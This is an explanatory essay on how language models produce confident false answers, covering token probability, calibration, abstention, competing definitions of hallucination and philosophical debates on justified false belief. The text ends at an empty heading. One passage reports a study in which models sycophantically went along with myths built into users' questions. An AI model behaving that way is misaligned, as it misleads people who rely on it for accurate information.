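# Whether a language model's confident false answers are hallucinations, guesses, or correct but false

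## How a model produces an answer, and four things called its confidence

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them factual questions much as they once asked search engines. Some of the answers are false, and the false ones are often written as fluently and assuredly as the true ones. Such an answer is usually called a "hallucination", though some researchers describe it as a guess. Sometimes there is a decent case that the model handled the text it drew on correctly, but the text was wrong. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know roughly how a model produces an answer and what "confident" means, since the word is used for at least four different quantities.

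### From a question to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A short word is usually one token, and a longer word may take several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. No step in this loop looks up facts. If the system has a search tool, the documents it finds are added to the text, and the model continues predicting from there.

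The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. As OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A falsehood that many web pages repeat therefore changes the numbers just as a truth would. Pretraining produces a base model, which simply continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, as if the text were an exam.

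Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers train it further on example conversations, then typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This stage strongly affects whether a model attempts a hard question or declines it. Declining is also a string of tokens, so when a user asks for a date, the model splits probability between "I don't know" and the possible dates.

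Researchers at Anthropic traced that competition inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). They found a circuit, meaning a set of connected internal components, that is active by default and leads the model to write that it lacks the information. When the question concerns the basketball player Michael Jordan, a component that responds to well-known names suppresses the circuit, and the model answers. For the unknown name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" components, the model wrote, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. In this model, then, the mechanism that permits an answer is separate from the information needed to give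 it. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and other models may work differently.

### Four quantities under one name

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person whom the training text barely mentions, and the model gives each of 25 dates, including 3 July, a probability of 4%. It writes dates as a day and then a month, with one token for each. Two of the 25 dates fall on the third of a month, so the token "03" has a probability of 8%. After "03", the token "07" has a probability of 50%. The full answer "03-07" therefore has a probability of 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4%.

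That product is the *token probability* of the answer. For an answer of n tokens the rule is:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This rule gives long answers tiny probabilities even when each step was likely, so many researchers take the geometric mean of the factors instead. For 3 July, this raises the "confidence" from 4% to 20% (√0.04 = 0.2), although the model's probability for each step is the same.

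The text before the answer matters even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and varied the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The answers had an average score (a geometric mean) of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the longer prompt under which the models had originally produced them. A token probability therefore describes an answer in a particular context, and is incomplete when reported without the prompt.

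*Agreement across samples* is how often the model gives the same answer to a repeated question. A simple measure, used in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. In the invented example, 3 July would appear in about 4 samples out of 100. Three samples would all give different dates with probability (24/25) × (23/25), or about 88%.

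Sampled answers have to be counted by meaning rather than wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it splits its probability evenly over those three wordings, each gets at most a third, even though every sample gives the same answer. Sampling at temperature 0 would instead overstate agreement, because the software would return the same birthday every time, even though that answer has only 4% of the probability.

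*Stated confidence* is what the model reports, in words or as a number, when someone asks how sure it is. Kim and Kang, for instance, prompted for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The report is itself generated text, so a model that put 4% on 3 July can then write "90%".

So far, studies have found that the two numbers don't track each other very closely. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight multiple-choice or yes/no tasks, and compared the ratings with the probability of the option each model chose. The average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 would mean none. On a hard ten-option exam, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points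 higher than token probability. The models in that study got only 16% to 29% of the questions right, so they were weak by current standards.

Newer models may do better on a related test. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence roughly 95% of the time. This is a good result, but the sample is tiny, with eight or nine errors per model. The test also measures whether stated confidence is higher for right answers, not whether it matches the token probability.

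The fourth is *assertive tone*, the absence of any hedge in the answer, whatever the other three measures are. In the example, the model writes "Her birthday is 3 July." It would have written any of the other 24 dates in the same unhedged form, because that is how people write birthdays. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that base models rarely express doubt unprompted because they learn from authoritative internet text. Readers notice tone, but it is a poor guide to the model's underlying probabilities. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found only a weak correlation between how assertive people judged a model's text to be and the model's internal certainty.

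A single answer can have a token probability of 4%, turn up in 4% of samples, come with a stated confidence of 90% and contain no hedge. Someone using a chatbot normally sees only the last of these, the tone. "The model was confident" might therefore be true on one measure and false on another.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a model is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it holds at 90% confidence are true, as are about 4% of those it holds at 4%. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one false answer doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. The model in the birthday example could have perfectly calibrated token probabilities and still, over a hundred obscure people, state about 96 false birthdays without hedging.

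Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help distinguish its true answers from its false ones. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is true or false.

A model's calibration depends on its training and on which kind of confidence is measured. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, drawing 50 samples per question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, so when 70% of samples agreed on an answer, it was right about 70% of the time. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three models in one lineage, the base model and a version further trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated,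 but a version trained on preferences between answers was not. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, even in base models. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between base and post-trained models in stated confidence, which differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in models trained to follow instructions.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". A hedged answer such as "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" is not an abstention, because it still names a date, which a grader can mark wrong. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time and its older o4-mini 1% of the time.

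### Five false answers

Five cases will serve as test material, each under a fixed name.

*The birthday* is a real exchange. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, and hedged none of them. The true date is in autumn. No two answers matched, so agreement across the three samples was as low as possible, but the tone was as assertive as a bare date can be.

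In *the common misconception*, a model repeats with near certainty a false claim that much of its training text also makes. The claim has high token probability, appears in every sample, and gets a high confidence number if someone asks for one. Post-training has removed many of the famous examples, so the remaining ones tend to be obscure. Meyer and colleagues found some among their trivia errors. Of 17 wrong answers from the two models, six came back unchanged in all three extra samples, including a mistaken claim about where the ambulance originated. Their data cannot show that the training text caused the error in each case, but stable errors are expected when it does.

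*The outdated fact* was true when training ended and is false now. Pretraining stops at a fixed date, called the knowledge cutoff. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* lists this cutoff among the reasons a fluent answer can be wrong. For example, a model's training text ends in March, and a country changes its prime minister in June. If someone asks the model in July who holds the office, and it has no search tool, it names the person who held it in March.

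In *the misprint*, the error is in a document that the user supplies. A company opened in 1987, but its annual report misprints the year as 1978. The user pastes in the report and asks when the company opened. The model answers "1978", which matches the report but is false.

*The reworded question* is one that a model answers correctly in one wording and confidently gets wrong in another. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies the strict form, where the second wording is a paraphrase with the same meaning, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures how often such a paraphrase turns a right answer wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used a looser form. They took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and added a chatty preamble in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and some of those wrong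 answers scored high on the usual measures of certainty. The preamble adds words and changes the tone, but the user still wants the same fact.

These answers could be called hallucinations, guesses, or correct but false. OpenAI defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates, though other definitions are narrower. A guess is an answer given without enough support to count as known. A correct-but-false answer meets some standard, such as agreement with the training text or a supplied document, but is false of the world. Which label fits the birthday, the common misconception, the outdated fact, the misprint, and the reworded question?

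## Answers that are correct by one standard and false by another

The five answers are all false, but not all by the same standard. "1978" conflicts with the company's real history but matches its annual report. We therefore need to know which standard an answer fails before we label it. Researchers use at least five standards and often don't say which one they mean.

*The world now* is the state of things when the user asks, which is usually what the user wants to know. *The world at the cutoff* is the state of things when the model's training text ended. *The supplied source* is a document in the prompt. *The training text* is everything the model learned from, true or not. *The answer key* is the list of answers that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) counts as correct.

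| Case | World now | World at the cutoff | Supplied source | Training text | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birthday | False | False | None | Little or no support | Wrong |
| The common misconception | False | False | None | Agrees with much of it | Wrong, unless the key repeats the misconception |
| The outdated fact | False | True | None | Agrees | Depends on the key's date |
| The misprint | False | False | Agrees | Silent, or in conflict | Right if the key comes from the report, wrong if it comes from company records |
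| The reworded question | False | False | None | Probably in conflict | Wrong |

The training-text column is partly inferred, because most developers don't publish their training text. The model answered the reworded question correctly in its original wording, which suggests that the text contained the fact. The answers about the birthday and the reworded question fail every standard that applies to them, while the common misconception, the outdated fact and the misprint can each pass at least one.

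Outdated facts can matter a good deal in practice. *Breaking barriers*, a study of an HIV-prevention chatbot in South Africa, found that the chatbot was sometimes wrong where care guidelines had changed after the underlying models were released. The chatbot had no source of information besides those models, so it gave advice that had once been right.

Some benchmarks mark a false answer as correct. FaithEval includes passages that contradict common knowledge, and its answer key follows the passage. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *HalluLens* that models often answer these questions from common knowledge instead, and so are marked wrong for true answers.

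### Vague answers, compound answers and fiction

Some answers are hard to call true or false even by a fixed standard. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods, includes a question about which EU countries have "big" reserves of oil. According to its answer key, none do. Llama 3.1 models tended to reply that the EU isn't known for big reserves, though some members, such as Denmark, have some oil. Bang and colleagues point out that the benchmark marks this reply wrong, although it may differ from the key only in what counts as "big".

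Lin and colleagues allowed for inexact answers by giving each answer a score from 0 to 1, which can be read as the probability that it is true. They then applied a cutoff to get their headline percentages. But a score of 0.5 could mean either that a precise claim has an even chance of being true or that everyone agrees a claim is roughly half right.

A longer answer usually makes several claims, some of which may be true and others false. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. A model that repeats the posts therefore gives the correct number but describes it falsely, so Tian and Rizoiu scored the number and the arrest claim separately.

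Bang and colleagues had a program split long answers into small claims and check each one against Wikipedia. Splitting an answer makes the question clearer, but the program's final verdicts were not very reliable, matching those of human checkers 76.8% of the time.

An answer can also be true within a story but false about the real world. One TruthfulQA question is what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. GPT-3 (OpenAI's large model of 2020) answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories and don't govern real machines. Lin and colleagues counted only literal truth about the real world, so they also marked as false any claim that holds only within a belief system, such as that Libras have friendly personalities. This standard seems reasonable for a question about what AIs "currently" follow, but it would be wrong for a question about Asimov's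 plots, and many real questions don't make clear which standard the user means.

### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark's answer key can itself be false. According to TruthfulQA's key, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Bang and colleagues point out that this became outdated when Thailand decriminalized cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out, and that the question asks only where "weed" is legal, which could include medicinal use.

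It is less clear how common such errors are. Lin and colleagues asked an outsider to choose between one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions. The outsider disagreed with the key on 7, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these were the outsider's mistakes. Bang and colleagues later estimated that a Llama model could be factually correct on more than 200 items, about a quarter of the benchmark, that were scored as wrong. But that figure includes faults in the scoring as well as in the key. The usual scoring method compares the token probabilities of ready-made answers, and a false answer can get a higher probability because its tone is closer to the model's style.

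Newer benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. One test in HalluLens uses 5,000 questions and answers that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages. Bang and colleagues checked a subset and found that 2.8% of the answers were wrong. If that rate holds for the whole set, a model that answered every question correctly would still have about 140 answers marked wrong. This hardly affects the score of a model that is wrong half the time, but if a model is actually wrong on 3% of the questions, about half of its recorded errors would come from mistakes in the answer key.

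### Hallucination and factual error in HalluLens

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, bases its definitions on the difference between these standards. A *factual* error conflicts with the world, as established by some outside authority. A *hallucination* conflicts with what the model had access to, either in training or in the prompt. It is *extrinsic* if the output is inconsistent with the training data, and *intrinsic* if the output is inconsistent with the input.

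The paper's main example is a model whose training text ends in September 2023. In late 2024, someone asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is false because Paris hosted the games that summer, but it isn't a hallucination under the paper's definition. In a second example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true of the world but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

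The birthday and the reworded question therefore count as hallucinations. The outdated fact does not, and neither does the common misconception, because the training text supports it. Contrary to ordinary usage, repeating the report's misprinted "1978" is a factual error but not a hallucination, while ignoring the report and writing the correct "1987" from memory would be a hallucination.

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from errors such as outdated facts because, they argue, the two problems need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but teaches it no new facts. Giving it a search tool helps with outdated facts. A single error rate would not show which remedy a model needs. Others have adopted the distinction, including *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which pairs HalluLens with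 a separate test of faithfulness to supplied documents.

Many researchers define "hallucination" differently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts any plausible but factually inaccurate response as a hallucination, including a common misconception. It also describes a "procedural hallucination", in which everything the model states is true but nothing in its training data supports it. An example would be a model that guessed Kalai's birthday correctly by luck.

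The HalluLens definition has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A large enough scrape of the web contains support for almost anything, including a flat Earth, so a model could make many false claims without hallucinating. Second, outsiders can rarely check the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia in its place, assuming that nearly every leading model has trained on it. If a model repeats a misconception from its training data that Wikipedia corrects, their test counts the output as a hallucination, although their definition doesn't.

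### How often models repeat widespread errors

The idea that a model can be wrong because it has learned its training text well goes back to TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has high likelihood on that text. They contrasted this with failures to learn, such as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), a number it had not learned from any text. GPT-3's answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck was an imitative falsehood because it repeated something people often write.

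This led to the unusual prediction that larger models should do worse because they learn their text better, and in 2021 they did. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues had chosen the questions partly by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% is not an estimate of how truthful the models were in general. The result is also dated. Bang and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated because its questions are now in training data.

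Newer experiments give better evidence that false text *causes* false answers. Tian and Rizoiu further trained three copies of a Qwen3.5 model on each of three sets of passages: the misleading bushfire posts, corrected versions of those posts, and neutral text. They then gave every copy 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. The three copies trained on the misleading posts varied a lot (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), so the exact rate is unreliable, but no copy in either comparison group asserted arrests in more than 1 of its 12 answers. The misleading passages made up less than 2% of the additional training text.

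Real training text usually contains both the error and its correction. To see which one a model learns, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P over all the false solutions that could have appeared)

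A model that only copied the frequencies in its text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share reached 59% in a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the errors all followed one false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and differences in length explained most of the shortfall from 50%. So training partly filtered out random mistakes but mostly failed to filter out a consistent one. One false rule of a different design was an exception, and these models are tiny by current standards. Still, the result fits common misconceptions fairly well, since a popular myth is the same mistake repeated many times.

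Today's large models nonetheless reject most famous myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o 24%. Two earlier groups of people had endorsed 51% and 63%. The test is a little generous, because a model that called every statement false would get a perfect score. Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, put 11 vaccine myths to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each in a sceptical and a convinced wording. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, but the experts didn't know which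 model had written which answer.

By contrast, *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reported that three models made errors on 44.8% of statements about autism, compared with 36.2% for people. The human figure doesn't match the study's item-by-item results, which average about 22% errors on myths and 28% on facts, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Models are less likely to correct a myth when the user's question assumes it is true. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 on myths about the brain and learning. Asked directly whether a myth was true, the models were wrong 26% to 27% of the time. When a question presupposed the myth, for example by asking for teaching materials for "visual learners", they failed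 to flag the mistake 51% to 66% of the time. Adding a request to correct unsupported assumptions reduced this to between 14% and 24%. Not all of those failures are false statements, since a model can list some diagrams without asserting that learning styles matter. But the results show that the models could often have corrected the myth and didn't.

A model can also favour a familiar answer that no text supports. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models tend to choose well-known wrong options over less-known right ones. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, whose Wikipedia page gets fewer views. A name can appear often in the training text without ever being given there as the answer to that question, so it would be a mistake to call such an answer "correct by the training text",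 even though it looks like a common misconception.

### Whether a false answer can be reasonable

Calling an answer correct but false often suggests that the answer was reasonable and the evidence was at fault, which is a stronger claim than that the answer matches some text. The argument is that good evidence sometimes supports a falsehood, and an answer that follows good evidence is reasonable, so some false answers are reasonable. For example, an accountant who reads "1978" in a company's annual report and sees no sign of a misprint has done nothing obviously wrong by believing it, even if it is false.

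Philosophers have debated a more extreme case. Suppose a demon feeds someone a lifetime of illusions, so that her experiences are just like yours but nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. In *Justification and Truth* (1984), Stewart Cohen used this case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The victim's eyesight and memory produce mostly false beliefs, so on a simple version of the theory she isn't justified in believing anything she sees. Cohen thought this was clearly wrong, since she has the same experiences as you and reasons from them just as well. He also compared a victim who reasons carefully with one who relies on wishful thinking and guesswork. Both are nearly always wrong, so a theory based only on how often they are right can't explain the real difference between them. This test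 for theories of justification is called the "new evil demon problem", after Descartes's older demon, which raised doubts about whether we know anything.

Timothy Williamson rejects the conclusion in *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios*, arguing that the basic rule for belief is to believe only what you know. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a false belief always breaks the rule and is never fully justified. The careful victim has a good excuse, however, because she is disposed to follow the rule and believes what a person with that disposition would believe in her position. On this view, we confuse being justified with being blameless, as we might with someone who breaks a promise because of a train strike.

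One could reply that "excused" covers too much. Someone hypnotized into believing nonsense also has an excuse, but the careful victim seems to be doing better. Williamson can answer that the two excuses differ in kind, because the hypnotized person doesn't believe what a good knower would believe. The dispute is then largely about which achievement to call "justified". Both philosophers can agree that the accountant did better than someone who picked a year at random, and that the accountant's belief is still false.

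This carries over quite well to the model in the misprint case, if we set aside whether a model has beliefs. The model had one relevant document and reported what it contained. Cohen's side would call the answer reasonable and Williamson's would call it excusable, and the obvious repair on either view is to correct the document. In the birthday case, if the evidence leaves every day of the year about equally likely, each date has a chance of roughly 0.3%, which doesn't support asserting any of them. The researchers had also told DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew. A careful respondent would have declined, so the model's answer was neither reasonable nor excusable.

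### Whether training text is a model's evidence

The common misconception and the outdated fact are harder cases because the supposed evidence is the training text. There is some reason to treat that text as evidence, since the model's information about the world comes from it and the model's answers change when it changes. In the bushfire experiment, correcting the posts removed most of the false claims.

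That responsiveness isn't enough to justify a belief, since a blow to the head can change what someone believes without giving them any reason to believe it. A model also can't normally consult its training text. It retains the numbers that training adjusted, which give it some ability to reproduce what the text contained. But most of us can't remember where we learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and we still seem justified in believing it. So a model's lack of access to its training text doesn't rule out justification, unless people also lose theirs whenever they forget a source.

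A better objection is that evidence has to be weighed as a whole. The HalluLens rule requires only that some part of the training text support an answer, which is far too weak a test of reasonableness. For famous myths, the text typically contains the refutation as well, and models can produce it. Koopman and Zuccon asked four models to explain why each statement was a myth, then gave each model its own explanation to read before asking again. Belief in the myths fell to zero in three of the models and to 8% in GPT-4o. When they had the models write a passage defending each myth instead, belief rose to 51% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% in Llama 3.3. Evidently the models had learned both sides. If a model has learned a good refutation and still repeats the myth, the error can't be blamed entirely on its training text.

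If a thousand websites copy one mistaken article, a careful reader treats them as roughly one source. In pretraining, every copy that developers fail to remove adds weight to the error, so high token probability can reflect how often people have repeated a claim rather than how well the evidence supports it.

Williamson's own theory of evidence, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is stricter still, on which a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. A false sentence then can't be evidence, though the fact that many people have written it can be. The answer "many sources say the ambulance originated in such a place" might pass this test, while stating that origin as fact would fail.

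A model with an outdated fact can avoid a false answer without saying "I don't know." Its training text contained excellent evidence about who was prime minister in March, weaker evidence about July, and usually plenty of evidence that prime ministers change. The reasonable answer names the March prime minister and gives the date. Without the date, the answer becomes a claim about the present, which the evidence supports poorly.

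### The errors that a calibrated model should make

False answers can also be acceptable for a reason that doesn't depend on whether training text counts as evidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence. If it is calibrated, about 950 will be true and about 50 false. Those 50 errors don't show that its confidence was wrong, because if every answer had been true, the model would have been underconfident.

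Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, and 120 are false. A calibrated model would get about 50 wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain the other 70, because if the answers are independent, the number of errors typically varies by only about 7 (√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9). The model is overconfident, and one might say that 50 of its errors were bad luck and 70 were hallucinations.

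But no one can say which 70 of the 120 false answers these are, because the model gave all 1,000 answers with the same confidence. Its accuracy was 88%, so on average each answer had 7 percentage points too much confidence, and 7% of 1,000 is 70. The excess belongs to the whole batch, including the true answers. If the model gave the same answers at 88% confidence, it would be calibrated, but the same 120 answers would still be false.

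Breaking the errors down by topic can show roughly where a model is miscalibrated. Suppose 200 of the questions were about obscure people and the model got 80 of them wrong, while it got 40 of the other 800 wrong. At the expected error rate of 5%, it should have made 40 errors on the 800, which it did, and 10 on the 200, so the whole excess of 70 comes from the questions about obscure people. A developer could then train the model to hedge or abstain on such questions. But we still couldn't tell which 10 of the 80 errors were the expected ones, so calibration can't sort individual answers into unlucky errors and hallucinations.

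### Correct, or only explained

A sceptic could object that judging false answers by a second standard is too generous to the model. When the software produced "03-07" as Kalai's birthday, it multiplied the right numbers and drew a token according to the right probabilities, but that explains the answer without making it correct. If an answer counts as correct whenever the system did what its training led it to do, then every false answer is correct and the label is useless.

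The objection works against "correct given how the model operates", because no output could fail that standard. It doesn't work against the standard of matching the supplied source, because a model that reads "1978" and writes "1979" fails it. People also often have good reason to care whether an output matches its source. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract generally wants to know what the contract contains, including its mistakes. In the misprint case, "1978" would be simply true if the user had asked what year the report gives.

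A model can fail the standard of agreement with its training text, as it probably does on the reworded question, so the standard isn't empty. But hardly anyone who asks a chatbot where the ambulance originated wants to know what its training text most often says. For the common misconception, then, knowing that the answer matches the training text helps a developer find the cause of the error but gives the user no reason to call the answer correct.

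## What definitions of hallucination require

An answer can meet one standard and fail another, so a definition of "hallucination" must specify a standard. It may also include other requirements, such as that the answer be believable or contain no hedge. Researchers have changed these requirements over the years, and the older meanings are still used alongside the newer ones.

### How the meaning changed

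*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was a positive term for adding convincing detail to an image, for example to sharpen a blurry picture or fill in a missing part.

Researchers in machine translation used "hallucination" for the smooth sentences their systems sometimes produced that had little to do with the original. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) quotes an early description of such output as "fluent but irrelevant". In an example from Ji and colleagues' survey, a system translates a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." Researchers in summarization then applied the word to summaries containing claims that the original article didn't support.

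In both tasks the standard was a supplied text. Question answering often has no supplied text, and Ji and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers in that field had no settled definition and mostly treated world knowledge as the "source". When the source is world knowledge, an unfaithful answer is a factually false one. *AI Hallucinations* found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and no consistent definition since.

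More recently, some researchers have narrowed the term to confident errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues for this definition, though by its count only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident or plausible error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in more than one sense. It introduces hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence, but later also applies the word to image generators that leave out something the user asked for, such as a dog, even though an image with a missing object doesn't state anything.

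Most of these definitions combine some of four conditions: the output lacks support, it is false, it is plausible, and it is confident. We can see what each condition adds by looking for an output that meets only the other three.

### Lack of support

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination in a summary as a span of words that the input document doesn't support. Paraphrases of the document count as supported, as does anything a reader could infer from it.

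They divided hallucinations into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents something in the document, and an *extrinsic* one adds something that isn't there. One of their articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A system's summary called his rival "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which was intrinsic because the article mentioned Khan but not as a former mayor. Another summary was about "Nigel Goldsmith", and the "Nigel" was extrinsic. (HalluLens uses the same two words, but there "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the training data.)

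The misprinted "1978" meets the other three conditions because it is false, believable and unhedged, but it fails this one because the annual report supports it. It therefore isn't a hallucination by Maynez and colleagues' rule, though it is under definitions that don't require a lack of support.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends a lot on which text can support it. Suppose a model reproduces a real person's phone number from its training text. Ji and colleagues call this a hallucination because the number isn't in the input, but under the HalluLens definition it isn't one, because the number is in the training data.

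NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, uses "confabulation" for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and for outputs that diverge from the input. Both possible answers to the misprint fit this definition, "1978" because it is false and "1987" because it departs from the report. To avoid both problems, the model would have to write something like "The report gives 1978, but this may be a misprint."

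### Falsity

The falsity condition requires at least one claim in the output to be false of the world. Most current definitions include this condition, but the definition from Maynez and colleagues does not. An output that fails only this condition is unsupported, plausible, unhedged and true.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that summaries commonly include correct information that is not in the source. One article in their data mentioned only a "Mr Juncker", but the summary by a model called BART referred to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct but did not appear in the article.

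Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's summaries. They found 862 that were missing from the article, of which 441 were true and 421 were not factual. About half of the additions were therefore true, perhaps slightly more, because the labellers counted an addition as non-factual when they could find no evidence either way. Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can help the reader, so systems shouldn't be trained to avoid all hallucinations.

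A year earlier, Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because three of the four systems in the earlier study had no pretraining and so had little background knowledge to add. The pretrained system made true additions most often. The two studies also counted different things, since Maynez and colleagues marked spans of any kind. They also had people check the journalists' own summaries, which often contained true facts that the articles lacked. In the London example, the journalist's summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which the article didn't, so a definition that requires only lack of support would count the year as a hallucination.

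BART's training text very likely contained Juncker's first name, though, so the name had support from outside the article and probably wasn't a lucky guess. Kalai's birthday is a better test, because DeepSeek-V3 had little or no support from any source for its answers. If one of its three attempts had happened to give the true birthday, the model would have produced it in much the same way as the false dates. A definition that requires falsity would still put the true date in a different category from the other two. Li and colleagues, who count a lucky true answer as a "procedural hallucination", would put all three dates in the same category.

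For diagnosing the model, the second approach seems better, since the lucky date is no evidence that the model had the information. But it is harder to apply, because finding out whether a true answer had any support is much harder than comparing an answer with a benchmark's key. Cao and colleagues had some success at the related task of distinguishing true additions from false ones. They computed the probability of each name or number with and without the article, expecting that the article would do little to raise the probability of a false addition. A simple classifier using both probabilities was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the better of two baselines. However, this method doesn't identify the lucky guesses among the true additions.

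### Plausibility

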